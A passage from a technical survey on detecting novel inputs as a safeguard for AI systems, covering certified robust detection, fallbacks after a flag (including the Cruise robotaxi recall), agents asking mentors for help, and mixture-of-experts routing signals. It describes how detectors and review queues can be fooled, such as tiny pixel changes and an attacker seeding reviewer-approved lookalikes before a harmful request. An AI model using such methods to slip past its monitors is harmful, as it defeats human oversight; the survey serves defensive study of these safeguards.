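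- Outlier exposure improved detection on most tests of new classes, but it lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. A system that could have coped with a blurry photograph may then fail on it.

The strongest reply is that a signal can be useful to a safeguard without being exact. In MOOD, novelty scores helped catch new kinds of failure, even though they measured only how unusual a conversation's text and activations were. Li and colleagues themselves accept that training on broad data generally improves detection. A more flexible detector, or one that used earlier layers of the network, might also separate images that their linear classifier could not.

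Li and colleagues would prefer to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this requires assumptions about what novel inputs look like. They admit that in fields such as autonomous driving each novel input may be different. Developers who can't make such assumptions have to use an indirect signal. This defense of indirect signals is convincing only for kinds of novelty on which someone has measured recall, because the scores aren't guaranteed to work on other kinds.

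### Guarantees for slightly altered inputs

A detector that passes an ordinary test can still fail when someone deliberately alters the inputs. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) showed an image of a chimpanzee to a classifier that sorts images into ten classes of animals and vehicles. After training with outlier exposure, the classifier was only 15% confident that the chimpanzee was a dog. Its confidence rose to 100% after a hardly visible change of at most 0.01 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

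Their method calculates a single upper limit on the confidence that holds for every such alteration. It starts with a range for each pixel, then works out a range for each number in the next layer, and so on through the network. If a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, these ranges limit how far one class's logit can exceed another's. If there are ten classes and no logit can exceed any other by more than 0.5, the confidence can't exceed $1/(1 + 9e^{-0.5})$, or about 15%.

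Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks to keep this limit low on a large collection of outlier images. One of these networks had a guaranteed confidence below 22.7% on the chimpanzee image under any alteration of the same size. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with images from CIFAR-100 as the novel inputs. The last two columns assume that an attacker alters every novel image.

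| Training method | Classification accuracy | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC under the strongest attacks found | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training on outliers | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Certified training, 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| Certified training, all outliers | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

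Outlier exposure performed best on unaltered images but worst under attack. Adversarial training resisted the known attacks best, but a stronger attack might still defeat it. Certified training guarantees a minimum level of detection, though on this task that minimum is close to chance, and certifying every outlier made detection on unaltered images much worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute that decline to outlier images that showed CIFAR-10's own classes.

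The method did far better when familiar and novel images were easier to tell apart. When a classifier of house numbers was tested with CIFAR-10 photographs as the novel inputs, certified training on all outliers guaranteed an AUROC of 98.1%, with a classification accuracy of 96.3%. Each guarantee covers only small changes to a particular image and doesn't limit the classifier's confidence on a new kind of object, so developers still have to test on varied kinds of novel input.

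### Risk measured by the worst of many inputs

Vasiliuk (2025), in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposes judging a system by its expected maximum risk instead of its average risk. Expected maximum risk is the worst loss to expect among a limited number of inputs. It depends on how common novel inputs are and how many inputs the system processes.

Suppose a model errs on 5% of familiar inputs, and each error causes a loss of 1. One input in 10,000 is novel, and missing it causes a loss of 100. Raising the detector's recall from 50% to 90% reduces the average loss per input only from 0.055 to 0.051. The expected worst loss falls much more if the system processes many inputs.

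| Inputs processed | Expected worst loss, 50% recall | Expected worst loss, 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 64 |

For a system that will process only 100 inputs, the better detector makes little difference. At 10,000 inputs, it removes most of the risk. At 100,000, even 90% recall leaves a 63% chance of missing at least one novel input, so the developers would need a much better detector or a way to make each miss less harmful.

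Vasiliuk uses this kind of analysis to determine when detection is essential or redundant. On popular image benchmarks, errors on familiar inputs often account for most of the overall risk, so once detection is good enough, developers may gain more by improving accuracy on those inputs. The level of detection needed depends on the loss from a missed novel input. If that loss were 10,000 in the example, the expected worst loss over 100 inputs would be about 51 with 50% recall and 11 with 90%, and the better detector would be worth having even for such a short run.

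## Handling an input once it is flagged

A detector prevents harm only if the system handles the flagged input more safely than it otherwise would have. Five fallbacks are common, and each relies on an assumption that can fail on an unfamiliar input.

| Fallback | Delay | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | None | People with harmless requests get nothing | Giving no answer does no harm |
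| Ask a person | Seconds to days | The person's time | The person replies in time and recognises the danger |
| Switch to a simpler trusted policy | Almost none | Worse performance, and a second system to build and test | The simpler policy is safe in the new situation |
| Slow down | Almost none | Lost time | The danger falls with speed |
| Stop | The time it takes to stop | An unfinished task | Standing still is safe |

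A chatbot can easily refuse a flagged input, but someone who describes the symptoms of an overdose may be worse off without a reply. A service that refused every flagged conversation would also shut out its Swahili speakers if it used a monitor that flags nearly all harmless Swahili.

Asking a person takes time that a moving machine may not have. A car at 30 mph would travel about 130 metres while a remote operator spent ten seconds working out the scene. The car would have to slow down before asking, and stop if no reply came.

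Once an input is flagged, a simpler policy can take over at once. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design in which a monitor decides whether a learned model or a safe fallback policy controls the system. Its designers claim that only the fallback policy needs certification, but they left the design of the monitor to future work. If the monitor misses a novel input, the fallback policy does not take over.

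### When stopping or pulling over is unsafe

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. Tech Newsday's *Cruise driverless vehicles recalled for crash risks* (2023) reports that the taxi braked hard but rolled over her. The taxi then moved again to pull over, dragging her underneath.

Cruise told NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, that its collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. This could happen after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* notes that pulling over in this situation could increase the risk of injury. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary on October 2.

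Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. The fallback therefore depended on the car recognising an unusual scene correctly, which a fallback is supposed to make unnecessary. Developers would have little chance of finding such a fault in ordinary driving records. Of the 2,759 reports that Cruise gave the regulator, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and only five involved a collision with one.

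A rule that always stopped the car where it was would have its own risks. A later Cruise recall concerned unexpected braking, which may increase the risk that a vehicle following closely will hit the car from behind, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*.

Haider and colleagues measured how often stopping a robot arm would prevent an accident. They trained the arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 episodes. They then changed the environment in five ways and ran 100 episodes for each change. An episode counted as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. They replayed each critical episode, freezing the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the accident no longer happened.

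The last column gives results for the detector with the best average. This detector flags movements that a learned model of the arm and box fails to predict.

| Change | Critical episodes | Preventable by freezing | Average warning needed, in steps | Accidents flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 43% |
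| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 75% |
| Box moving at a constant speed | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 29% |

Freezing the arm could have prevented nearly all the accidents except those with the moving box. It could have prevented only 40% of those, because a frozen arm does not stop a box that is already sliding.

These problems barely showed in the usual detection measures. The three detectors each had an average AUROC of about 90% at telling changed environments from the original one, and the detector in the table scored 98% on the moving box. With thresholds that passed 99% of familiar data, the detectors gave timely warning of between 52% and 65% of accidents on average, but they also raised an alarm in 81% to 85% of the cases that did not need one. Most of these unnecessary alarms correctly detected a change that turned out not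 to be dangerous. If every alarm stopped the arm, it would do very little work in a changed environment, even where its ordinary policy would have coped.

### Why trial and error is not enough

An agent that never asks for help has to find out for itself which actions are safe. Suppose it can choose between two untried actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Trying an action reveals which one it is only after the choice is permanent, and avoiding both may mean giving up the high reward. The agent can solve the problem by asking one question of a mentor who knows which action is which.

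An agent that asked for help at every step would leave the mentor with all the work. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can ask less and less often and still be safe. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

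In general, an agent that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the inputs, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. The risk is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. The mentor always knows the safe action, but learning it in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next.

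Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. If the risk averages 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

The agent could escape by asking once in every section, but it would fail again in an environment with more sections. There can't be too many sections, because the risk within each one shrinks as it gets narrower. With as many sections as steps, and the same limit on how steeply risk can rise, an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of survival. But if questions become an ever smaller share of steps, the number of sections can always be set far above the number of questions and far below the number of steps. The chance of catastrophe then approaches 100% as the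 run gets longer.

### When questions can become rare

The positive results need two main assumptions. The first, local generalisation, is that the mentor's answer in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. For any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

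If $L$ is 0.5 and the states are 0.02 apart, reusing the mentor's answer changes the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail unless the two spots were far apart under the distance measure.

Local generalisation isn't enough, since the example with 10,000 sections satisfies it. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of states on which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions. For policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance", the VC dimension is 1, because no such policy brakes for the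 farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. In the example with sections, it equals the number of sections, which can grow without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the environment doesn't concentrate its states too heavily in a few places. Otherwise the class has to meet a stricter condition.

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, which decides whether to defer by comparing values in its world-models, this one needs only distances between states. At each step, it does the following:

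1. A learned policy proposes an action.
2. The agent looks up the states in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. It finds the one closest to the current state.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer, and adds the state and the answer to its reference set.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random on a small share of steps to improve the learned policy.

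Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one to $L\varepsilon$. Suppose a state is a single number, $L$ is 1, and the agent runs for 100 million steps. Under the 2025 paper's settings, the threshold $\varepsilon$ is then 0.0001, and the agent asks a question at random on 1% of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 1%.

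The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It defines regret as the difference between the total reward the mentor and the agent would earn from the same starting state. If the agent enters Hell when the mentor would have entered Heaven, its regret therefore includes the reward lost at every later step. Many earlier definitions compare the two only in the states the agent reaches, so an agent in Hell would count as successful because no other action there would do better.

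Under this stricter definition, a single mistake can reduce the reward by up to one unit on each of the $T$ steps. The total regret is therefore at most about $T$ times the bound on the added chance of catastrophe. Since that bound shrinks as $T$ grows, the average regret per step approaches zero. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero.

### The price of many dimensions

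If a state consists of $n$ numbers, the bounds on total regret and on the number of questions both grow in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

again ignoring constants and logarithms. Dividing by $T$ gives an average per step of $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table shows this average after 100 million steps and the number of steps needed to bring it down to 1%.

| Dimensions | Average after 100 million steps | Steps needed for 1% |
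|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 4.6% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 22% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 43% | $10^{44}$ |
| 2,048 | 99.6% | $10^{8196}$ |

At ten steps a second, 100 million steps take about four months. With ten dimensions, the agent could still ask on 43% of steps and lose 43% of the maximum reward without exceeding the bound. The last row sets the number of dimensions to the number of activations before the last layer of ResNet-50, where the bound guarantees practically nothing.

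This happens because the number of reference states needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. These are worst-case figures, and an agent might do much better if the states it encounters occupy only a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues also suggest that starting with recorded examples could improve the bounds significantly.

They do not consider their algorithm ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, it has to observe the whole state, and it needs exact distances, a requirement they compare to having a perfect OOD detector. If the distance did not reflect whether someone is lying under the car, the Cruise collision would count as familiar.

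### Experiments on when to ask

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested requests for help in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test, it could be anywhere, and an agent that had learned to run to the right often jumped over it. When the agent asked for help, an expert chose its next action. The expert was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places. Each experiment covered 1,000 randomly generated levels.

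Five rules had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its action. All five improved on having no help, with no significant difference between them, but the agent usually asked too late. It rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

Two other rules used Deep SVDD, a detector that learns a compact region around familiar inputs and flags anything outside it. It did better with the agent's internal activations than with the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. But asking at random clearly beat the five uncertainty rules and roughly matched the better version of Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because some came early in the level.

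Two further rules timed their requests much better and far outperformed all the others, but the researchers trained them on the test levels themselves, which real developers could not do. The rule that used the image triggered requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The rule that used only the agent's activations triggered them on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's activations barely represented the coin, which the agent could reach during training just by running right. A detector that relies on those activations can't register that the coin has moved.

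*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test, comparing 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. It evaluated over 2,600 policies for deciding when to ask an expert for help. The agent did not interact with the expert during training. Each step under the expert's control reduced the score by a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. For example, if the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and $\alpha$ is 0.5, each expert step deducts 0.05 points. Leaving the whole task to the expert then scores 5 points, while an agent that earns 9 points with help on 20 steps scores 8. The final score combines results over several values of $\alpha$.

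No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, so Deep SVDD's advantage in CoinRun does not seem to generalize.

Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds without the expert by simulating the test. They trained a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training tasks and used the fully trained agent as its expert. Methods tuned this way gave the best result in 14 environments. However, the simulation requires knowing roughly how badly the agent will perform in the new environment, which developers facing an unknown kind of input wouldn't know. The researchers also left out environments where they couldn't reproduce that level of performance.

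Developers should therefore test any rule for when to ask for help against asking at random equally often. If the rule does no better, its novelty score isn't improving the timing. Even then, random asking isn't a good safeguard in general. One of several early hints may be enough in these games, but an agent that asks at random on 10% of steps would face a single fatal decision without help 90% of the time.

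### Too many questions, and wrong answers

Danesh and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to each question and warn that frequent questions could burden human operators. In practice, each additional question also lengthens the wait for answers to the others. Suppose a reviewer can handle 30 questions an hour on average. If questions arrive at random and review times vary widely, standard queueing theory gives an average time from question to answer of $1/(30-\lambda)$ hours, where $\lambda$ is the number of questions per hour. That is 4 minutes at 15 questions an hour, 20 minutes at 27 and an hour at 29. At 33, the backlog grows by an average of three questions every hour.

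Unfamiliar inputs may also arrive in bursts, for example when a service opens in a new country. The system then needs a second fallback for alarms that nobody has time to review. Letting those inputs through would disable the safeguard when the most unfamiliar inputs are arriving. Grouping similar alarms and making one decision per group would reduce the reviewers' workload without ignoring any group.

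Tired reviewers may also miss more harmful cases, especially when there are hundreds of false alarms for each true one. Suppose a strict threshold produces 100 alarms a day, two of them harmful, and the reviewer recognises 90% of harmful cases. A looser threshold produces 400 alarms, three of them harmful, but the reviewer recognises only 40%. The reviewer then catches an average of 1.8 harmful cases a day with the strict threshold and 1.2 with the looser one, even though the detector has higher recall at the looser threshold.

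Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not recognise a new danger. Plaut and colleagues' theorems don't protect against this, because they measure the agent's performance against its mentor's. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time, an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

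A human reviewer may be seeing the flagged situation for the first time. The experiments avoided this difficulty too. In the games and mazes, the experts had trained on the test environments, and in the robot tasks they followed rules written for each task. A reviewer also needs enough context to judge the input. In the MOOD conversation about a music playlist, the assistant's cheerful last message looks harmless unless the reviewer sees the error before it.

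Developers can measure how often reviewers miss harmful cases by adding known ones to the review queue. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted cases, they probably miss 4 of every 10 similar real ones.

### Adding confirmed cases to the reference data

When a reviewer confirms that a flagged input is harmless, developers can add it to the data that defines what is familiar, much as Feng and colleagues did with 20 harmless Swahili conversations. Developers store the new activations if they use a nearest-neighbour score, or recalculate the averages and the covariance matrix if they use Mahalanobis distance. In both cases, they must then set the threshold again.

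Each confirmed case should go into either the reference set or the calibration set, but not both. The calibration set should also match real use. If 2% of conversations are now in Swahili, about 2% of the calibration conversations should be too.

A mistaken confirmation can do lasting damage. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, one wrong answer from the mentor can stop the agent from asking about the same action for any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. A score based on the fifth-nearest neighbour is less sensitive to a single mistake, but reviewers must confirm more harmless cases before the false alarms stop.

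Plaut and colleagues' reference set also stores the mentor's action with each state, so if the mentor has only driven slowly past a certain kind of obstacle, a proposal to drive past at full speed still triggers a question. A language-model service could similarly store each approved request with its response. Approving a polite refusal would then not make a detailed answer to the same request count as familiar.

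An attacker could exploit the updates by sending many harmless variants of a request until reviewers approve them, then sending a harmful one that resembles them. Developers can limit this by capping how many confirmed cases they accept from one user. They should also record who approved each case so they can remove a reviewer's mistakes and recalculate the threshold.

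## Whether modular and mixture-of-experts designs make a system more cautious

The safeguards described so far are added to models built without them. A system made of specialised parts might need fewer of them, because it could detect that none of its parts suits an input. Many language models already have something like these parts. Li and Wicker (2026) report in *Variational Routing* that every openly available model in the top fifty of LMArena, a public leaderboard, uses a mixture of experts. Developers adopted this design because it saves computation, so any effect on novel inputs is a by-product.

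### How a router picks experts

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Most of the parameters usually belong to a block in each layer that processes every token separately. A mixture of experts replaces this block with many smaller networks, the experts, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of them. Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, describes the usual procedure:

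1. The router compares the token's activations $u$ with a learned vector $v_i$ for each expert, which gives the expert a logit $l_i = u \cdot v_i$.
2. The softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to 1.
3. The router keeps the $K$ experts with the highest weights and rescales those weights to add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what these experts compute.

If three experts have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and $K$ is 2, the first two weights are rescaled to 0.74 and 0.26, and the third expert doesn't run. Granite 3.1, a small IBM model that Li used, has 40 experts in each of its 32 layers and runs eight per layer for each token, so it uses about 800 million of its 3.3 billion parameters at a time. A 200-token conversation involves 6,400 routing decisions.

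Developers normally train the experts and the router together, without deciding beforehand what each expert is for. They can instead train separate modules on domains they choose, such as medicine and law, and combine them afterwards. They then know which data each module learned from, so they can measure how far a new input lies from that data.

### What separate modules could add

Suppose three modules estimate the probability that answering a request would cause harm, and the system abstains if the combined estimate is above 0.10.

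| Module | Weight | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The weighted average is 0.042, so a system that averages would answer. A system that uses the highest estimate, 0.60, would abstain. If a router kept only the two modules with the highest weights, the third module, which gave the 0.60 estimate, would never run, and the average would fall to about 0.013. Skipping modules saves computation but can remove the only estimate high enough to make the system abstain.

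Bengio and colleagues' guardrail treats a committee of theories similarly, but its weight for each theory is the probability that the theory is true. A router's weight reflects how useful a module was for similar inputs in training. A weight of 0.05 doesn't mean that the third module's warning has a 5% chance of being right, so there is little reason to discount the warning so heavily.

Using the highest estimate increases false alarms, because some warnings will come from modules with no expertise in the subject. If each module's estimate wrongly exceeds the limit on 1% of harmless requests, and these errors are independent, a system with three modules will flag about 3% of harmless requests and one with 64 modules will flag about 47%. Developers can raise the limit until the whole system flags only 1%, but it will then miss more harmful requests.

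Separate modules could also help a system recognise an input that none of them covers. Suppose each module has its own novelty score and its own calibration set of familiar inputs, and the system abstains only when every module's conformal p-value is 1% or less. It then abstains on at most 1% of the inputs from each domain. For example, at most 1% of medical questions get a p-value that low from the medical module, and the system abstains on those only if every other module's p-value is also 1% or less.

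However, a novel input gets through if even one module mistakes it for a familiar one. If each module independently makes this mistake on 5% of novel inputs, a system with three modules lets through 14% of them, and one with 64 lets through 96%. Inputs can also fall between domains. A question that combines medicine and law may be unfamiliar to both the medical and the legal module, although the developers covered both subjects.

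### Why routing weights can hide a strange input

In an ordinary mixture of experts, the routing weights are the only ready-made sign of a poor match, and they can stay concentrated on one expert even when no expert suits a token. The weights always add up to 1, so they show only how well each expert matches relative to the others. For example, a strange input might produce router logits of (4, 0, 0, 0), which give the first expert a weight of 0.95. Logits of (−6, −10, −10, −10) produce exactly the same weights, even though every expert is a much worse match.

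Choosing a few experts makes this worse. With $K = 2$, the leading expert's weight rises from 0.95 to 0.98. The router is a softmax classifier whose classes are the experts, so it can make high-confidence errors for much the same reasons as other classifiers. Language models rescale activations before they reach the router, which keeps the logits bounded, but an unusual token's activation can still happen to point in the direction of one expert's vector.

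Every expert in a mixture-of-experts layer also receives activations from the same earlier layers. If those layers have discarded the detail that makes an input dangerous, no expert can recover it, and all of them may make the same mistake. Separately trained modules have less in common, but those that start from the same pretrained model can still have correlated errors, as can the members of an ensemble of guard models.

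The experts also may not have domains that a person would recognise. Li and Wicker note that routers can start sending too many tokens to a few experts during training. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use. An expert can avoid that penalty by handling an arbitrary mixture of tokens, and it is then unclear what it would mean for an input to fall outside every expert's domain.

### Uncertainty about the routing decision

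Li first tested how stable Granite's routing was by adding a little random noise to a router's input. The overlap between the old and new sets of experts averaged 0.65, where 1 means identical sets. This corresponds to keeping about 6.3 of the eight experts. The weights alone don't show that a choice could have changed so easily.

Li then replaced the routers in the least stable layers with Bayesian ones, which represent uncertainty about the routing decision. One version randomly switches off part of the router's input and repeats the calculation 35 times. Two others use a small extra network to predict how uncertain the logits are for each token; one treats the logits as independent, and the other includes the correlations between them. With the version that includes correlations, the overlap rose to 0.90, or about 7.6 experts out of eight.

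A fourth version learns a temperature $T$ for each token, divides the logits by it, and samples experts according to the resulting weights. With $T = 4$, the logits (4, 0, 0, 0) become (1, 0, 0, 0), and the leading expert's weight falls from 0.95 to 0.48. Training was supposed to produce high temperatures for ambiguous or unfamiliar tokens.

Li trained the model on multiple-choice questions about elementary science and tested whether various signals could pick out questions from other sources. The table gives the AUROC for medical exam questions.

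| Router | Entropy of expert selection | Router's own signal | Entropy of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | None | 76.2% |
| Random switching-off | 68.4% | 78.6% (logit variance) | 79.3% |
| Independent logits | 68.2% | 83.5% (logit variance) | 84.4% |
| Correlated logits | 69.2% | 84.4% (logit variance) | 85.3% |
| Learned temperature | 68.3% | 51.2% (temperature) | 81.2% |

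Making the router Bayesian barely improved the entropy of expert selection as a signal, but the variance of the logits was a much better one, possibly because softmax discards some of the uncertainty. If a router with two experts draws logits of (5, 1) on one pass and (1, −3) on the next, softmax produces the same weights both times, even though the logits have a large variance.

The learned temperature did no better than chance. Li attributes this to the training objective, which rewarded correct answers more strongly than high temperatures, so the temperature stayed low for every kind of input.

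With each Bayesian router, the entropy of the model's final answer did at least as well as the router's logit variance on all four sets of unfamiliar questions. Li concludes that the router's signals are decisively better than the entropy of the final answer, but this is roughly true only in comparison with the ordinary model's answers. The Bayesian routers improved the whole model's confidence estimates, and a developer who has those estimates gains little from also checking the router's signals. On a set of easy school science questions close to the training data, no signal exceeded 62.2%.

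On familiar questions, correlated logits also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 25.2 percentage points to 1.5, while accuracy barely changed, from 74.6% to 74.0%. The smaller gap would help a system that follows Chow's rule. However, on a model trained and tested on medical questions, the same router lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 49.4%, which seems inconsistent with Li's claim that calibration improved without sacrificing accuracy.

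*Variational Routing* extends this work to two other language models. The gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 12.7 points to 1.4 on Qwen-MoE and from 16.8 to 5.4 on DeepSeek-MoE, with almost no change in accuracy on elementary science questions. The router with correlated logits added about 1% to Granite's computation and memory use.

Li and Wicker's Granite results for detecting unfamiliar questions mostly match those in Li's thesis, except when the router uses a learned temperature. The entropy of expert selection then has an AUROC of 83.4% on medical questions, compared with 68.3% in the thesis. If the higher figure is right, routing weights can be a useful novelty signal after all. Li and Wicker suggest that the temperature amplifies the entropy for ambiguous inputs. But the temperature itself was again close to chance at detecting unfamiliar questions, and their main comparison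 doesn't include a router with one fixed temperature, which could show whether learning it matters. Building a safeguard on this result would be unwise before someone reproduces it.

In both works, the router sends each token to the usual number of experts, no matter how uncertain the routing is. Li does not use the signal to refuse an answer and leaves that to future work.

### Running more experts when the routing is uncertain

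Some systems change their behaviour when the routing is uncertain. In *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026) freeze a language model, add 16 small trainable experts to it, and vary how many are used for each token. Their method, CARE, takes experts in order of weight until their combined weight reaches a threshold (about 0.8 in their experiments). If the chosen experts disagree strongly, it adds up to two more.

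CARE starts with two experts when the router's weights are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and reaches its maximum of eight when the weight is spread evenly over 16 experts. But if the router gives one expert a weight of 0.95 on a strange input, CARE uses only that expert. It adds experts when the ones already chosen disagree, which can't happen with only one. An input that the router confidently sends to the wrong expert therefore gets the least scrutiny.

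Saliencro and colleagues tested CARE on questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. On harder or more ambiguous questions from the same fields, CARE was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a system that always used four experts. CARE also used four experts on average, so the gain came from distributing them better.

The same signals can serve as a novelty score. CARE's combination of routing entropy and expert disagreement separated harder questions from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 66.8%, compared with 64.0% for the highest output probability. Disagreement alone also scored 66.8%, so the routing weights added nothing at the setting Saliencro and colleagues used. Because the harder questions were in familiar subjects, the score may reflect difficulty more than novelty.

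When CARE answered only the 80% of shifted questions with the lowest uncertainty, its accuracy was 53.5%. If these were the same questions as in the main test, declining a fifth of them raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. A perfect rule would have declined only questions the model would have answered incorrectly, raising accuracy to about 66%.

Saliencro and colleagues treat the experts as an ensemble and interpret their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. They prove that their measure equals the experts' variance and is zero when the experts agree, but this doesn't show that disagreement reflects missing knowledge. Each member of an ordinary ensemble learns to give a complete answer, while experts in one network learn to produce a good weighted sum. Two equally weighted experts might therefore output 14 and 6 whenever the right result is 10, disagreeing widely even on familiar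 inputs.

### Turning expert disagreement into a range

Disagreement may be more useful after calibration. In *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, Badkul and Xie (2025) used a mixture of experts to predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. They tested their method, TESSERA, on molecules whose core structures (scaffolds) did not appear in training. For each molecule, TESSERA gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

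TESSERA starts from either the disagreement between experts or the variance they predict. It then uses held-out molecules with known binding strengths to work out how wide the ranges must be. If the ranges must extend three times the disagreement in each direction, a molecule with a disagreement of 0.5 gets a range of ±1.5 and one with a disagreement of 1.2 gets ±3.6.

| Method | Ranges that contained the true value | Average width | Ranking error |
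|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated expert signals | 40% and 48% | 1.07 and 1.49 | 0.64 and 0.58 |
| TESSERA, two versions | 91% and 91% | 4.03 and 4.76 | 0.64 and 0.58 |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 91% | 3.97 | 0.80 |

The ranking error is lower when the widest ranges belong to the predictions with the largest errors. The paper's labels for its two signals are inconsistent, so it is unclear which one ranked errors better. Without calibration, the ranges missed the true value more than half the time. Ordinary conformal prediction fixed this just as well without using the experts, but it gives nearly every molecule a range of the same width, whereas the experts indicated which predictions deserved less trust.

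These ranges would allow a pessimistic choice between molecules. In an invented example, one has a predicted strength of 8 with a range of ±3.6, and another has 7 with ±1.5. The lower ends are 4.4 and 5.5, so a cautious chemist would pick the second. Badkul and Xie expect the widths to help select molecules, but they didn't test this in their experiments.

They also warn that the guarantee can weaken when new inputs differ from the calibration data. Ordinary conformal prediction, whose intervals have a nearly fixed width, still covered 91% of the new molecules, which suggests that errors on them were about as large as in calibration. The test therefore doesn't show how well TESSERA would perform on unfamiliar molecules that cause much larger errors.

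### Routing weights compared with other novelty scores

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared routing weights with other novelty scores on one type of image network, ResNet-18, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The mixture of experts had five small expert networks, which all received the same activations from a shared ResNet-18. The novelty score was one minus the largest routing weight.

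The novel images were pictures of objects from 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, and random noise. The table gives the AUROC for most of the scores. ODIN slightly alters each image and softens the class probabilities before taking the highest one. Evidential learning and EpiNet build an estimate of uncertainty into training.

| Score | New objects | House numbers | Noise | Average |
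|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray's method (GOEN) | 90.8% | 93.7% | 100% | 94.8% |
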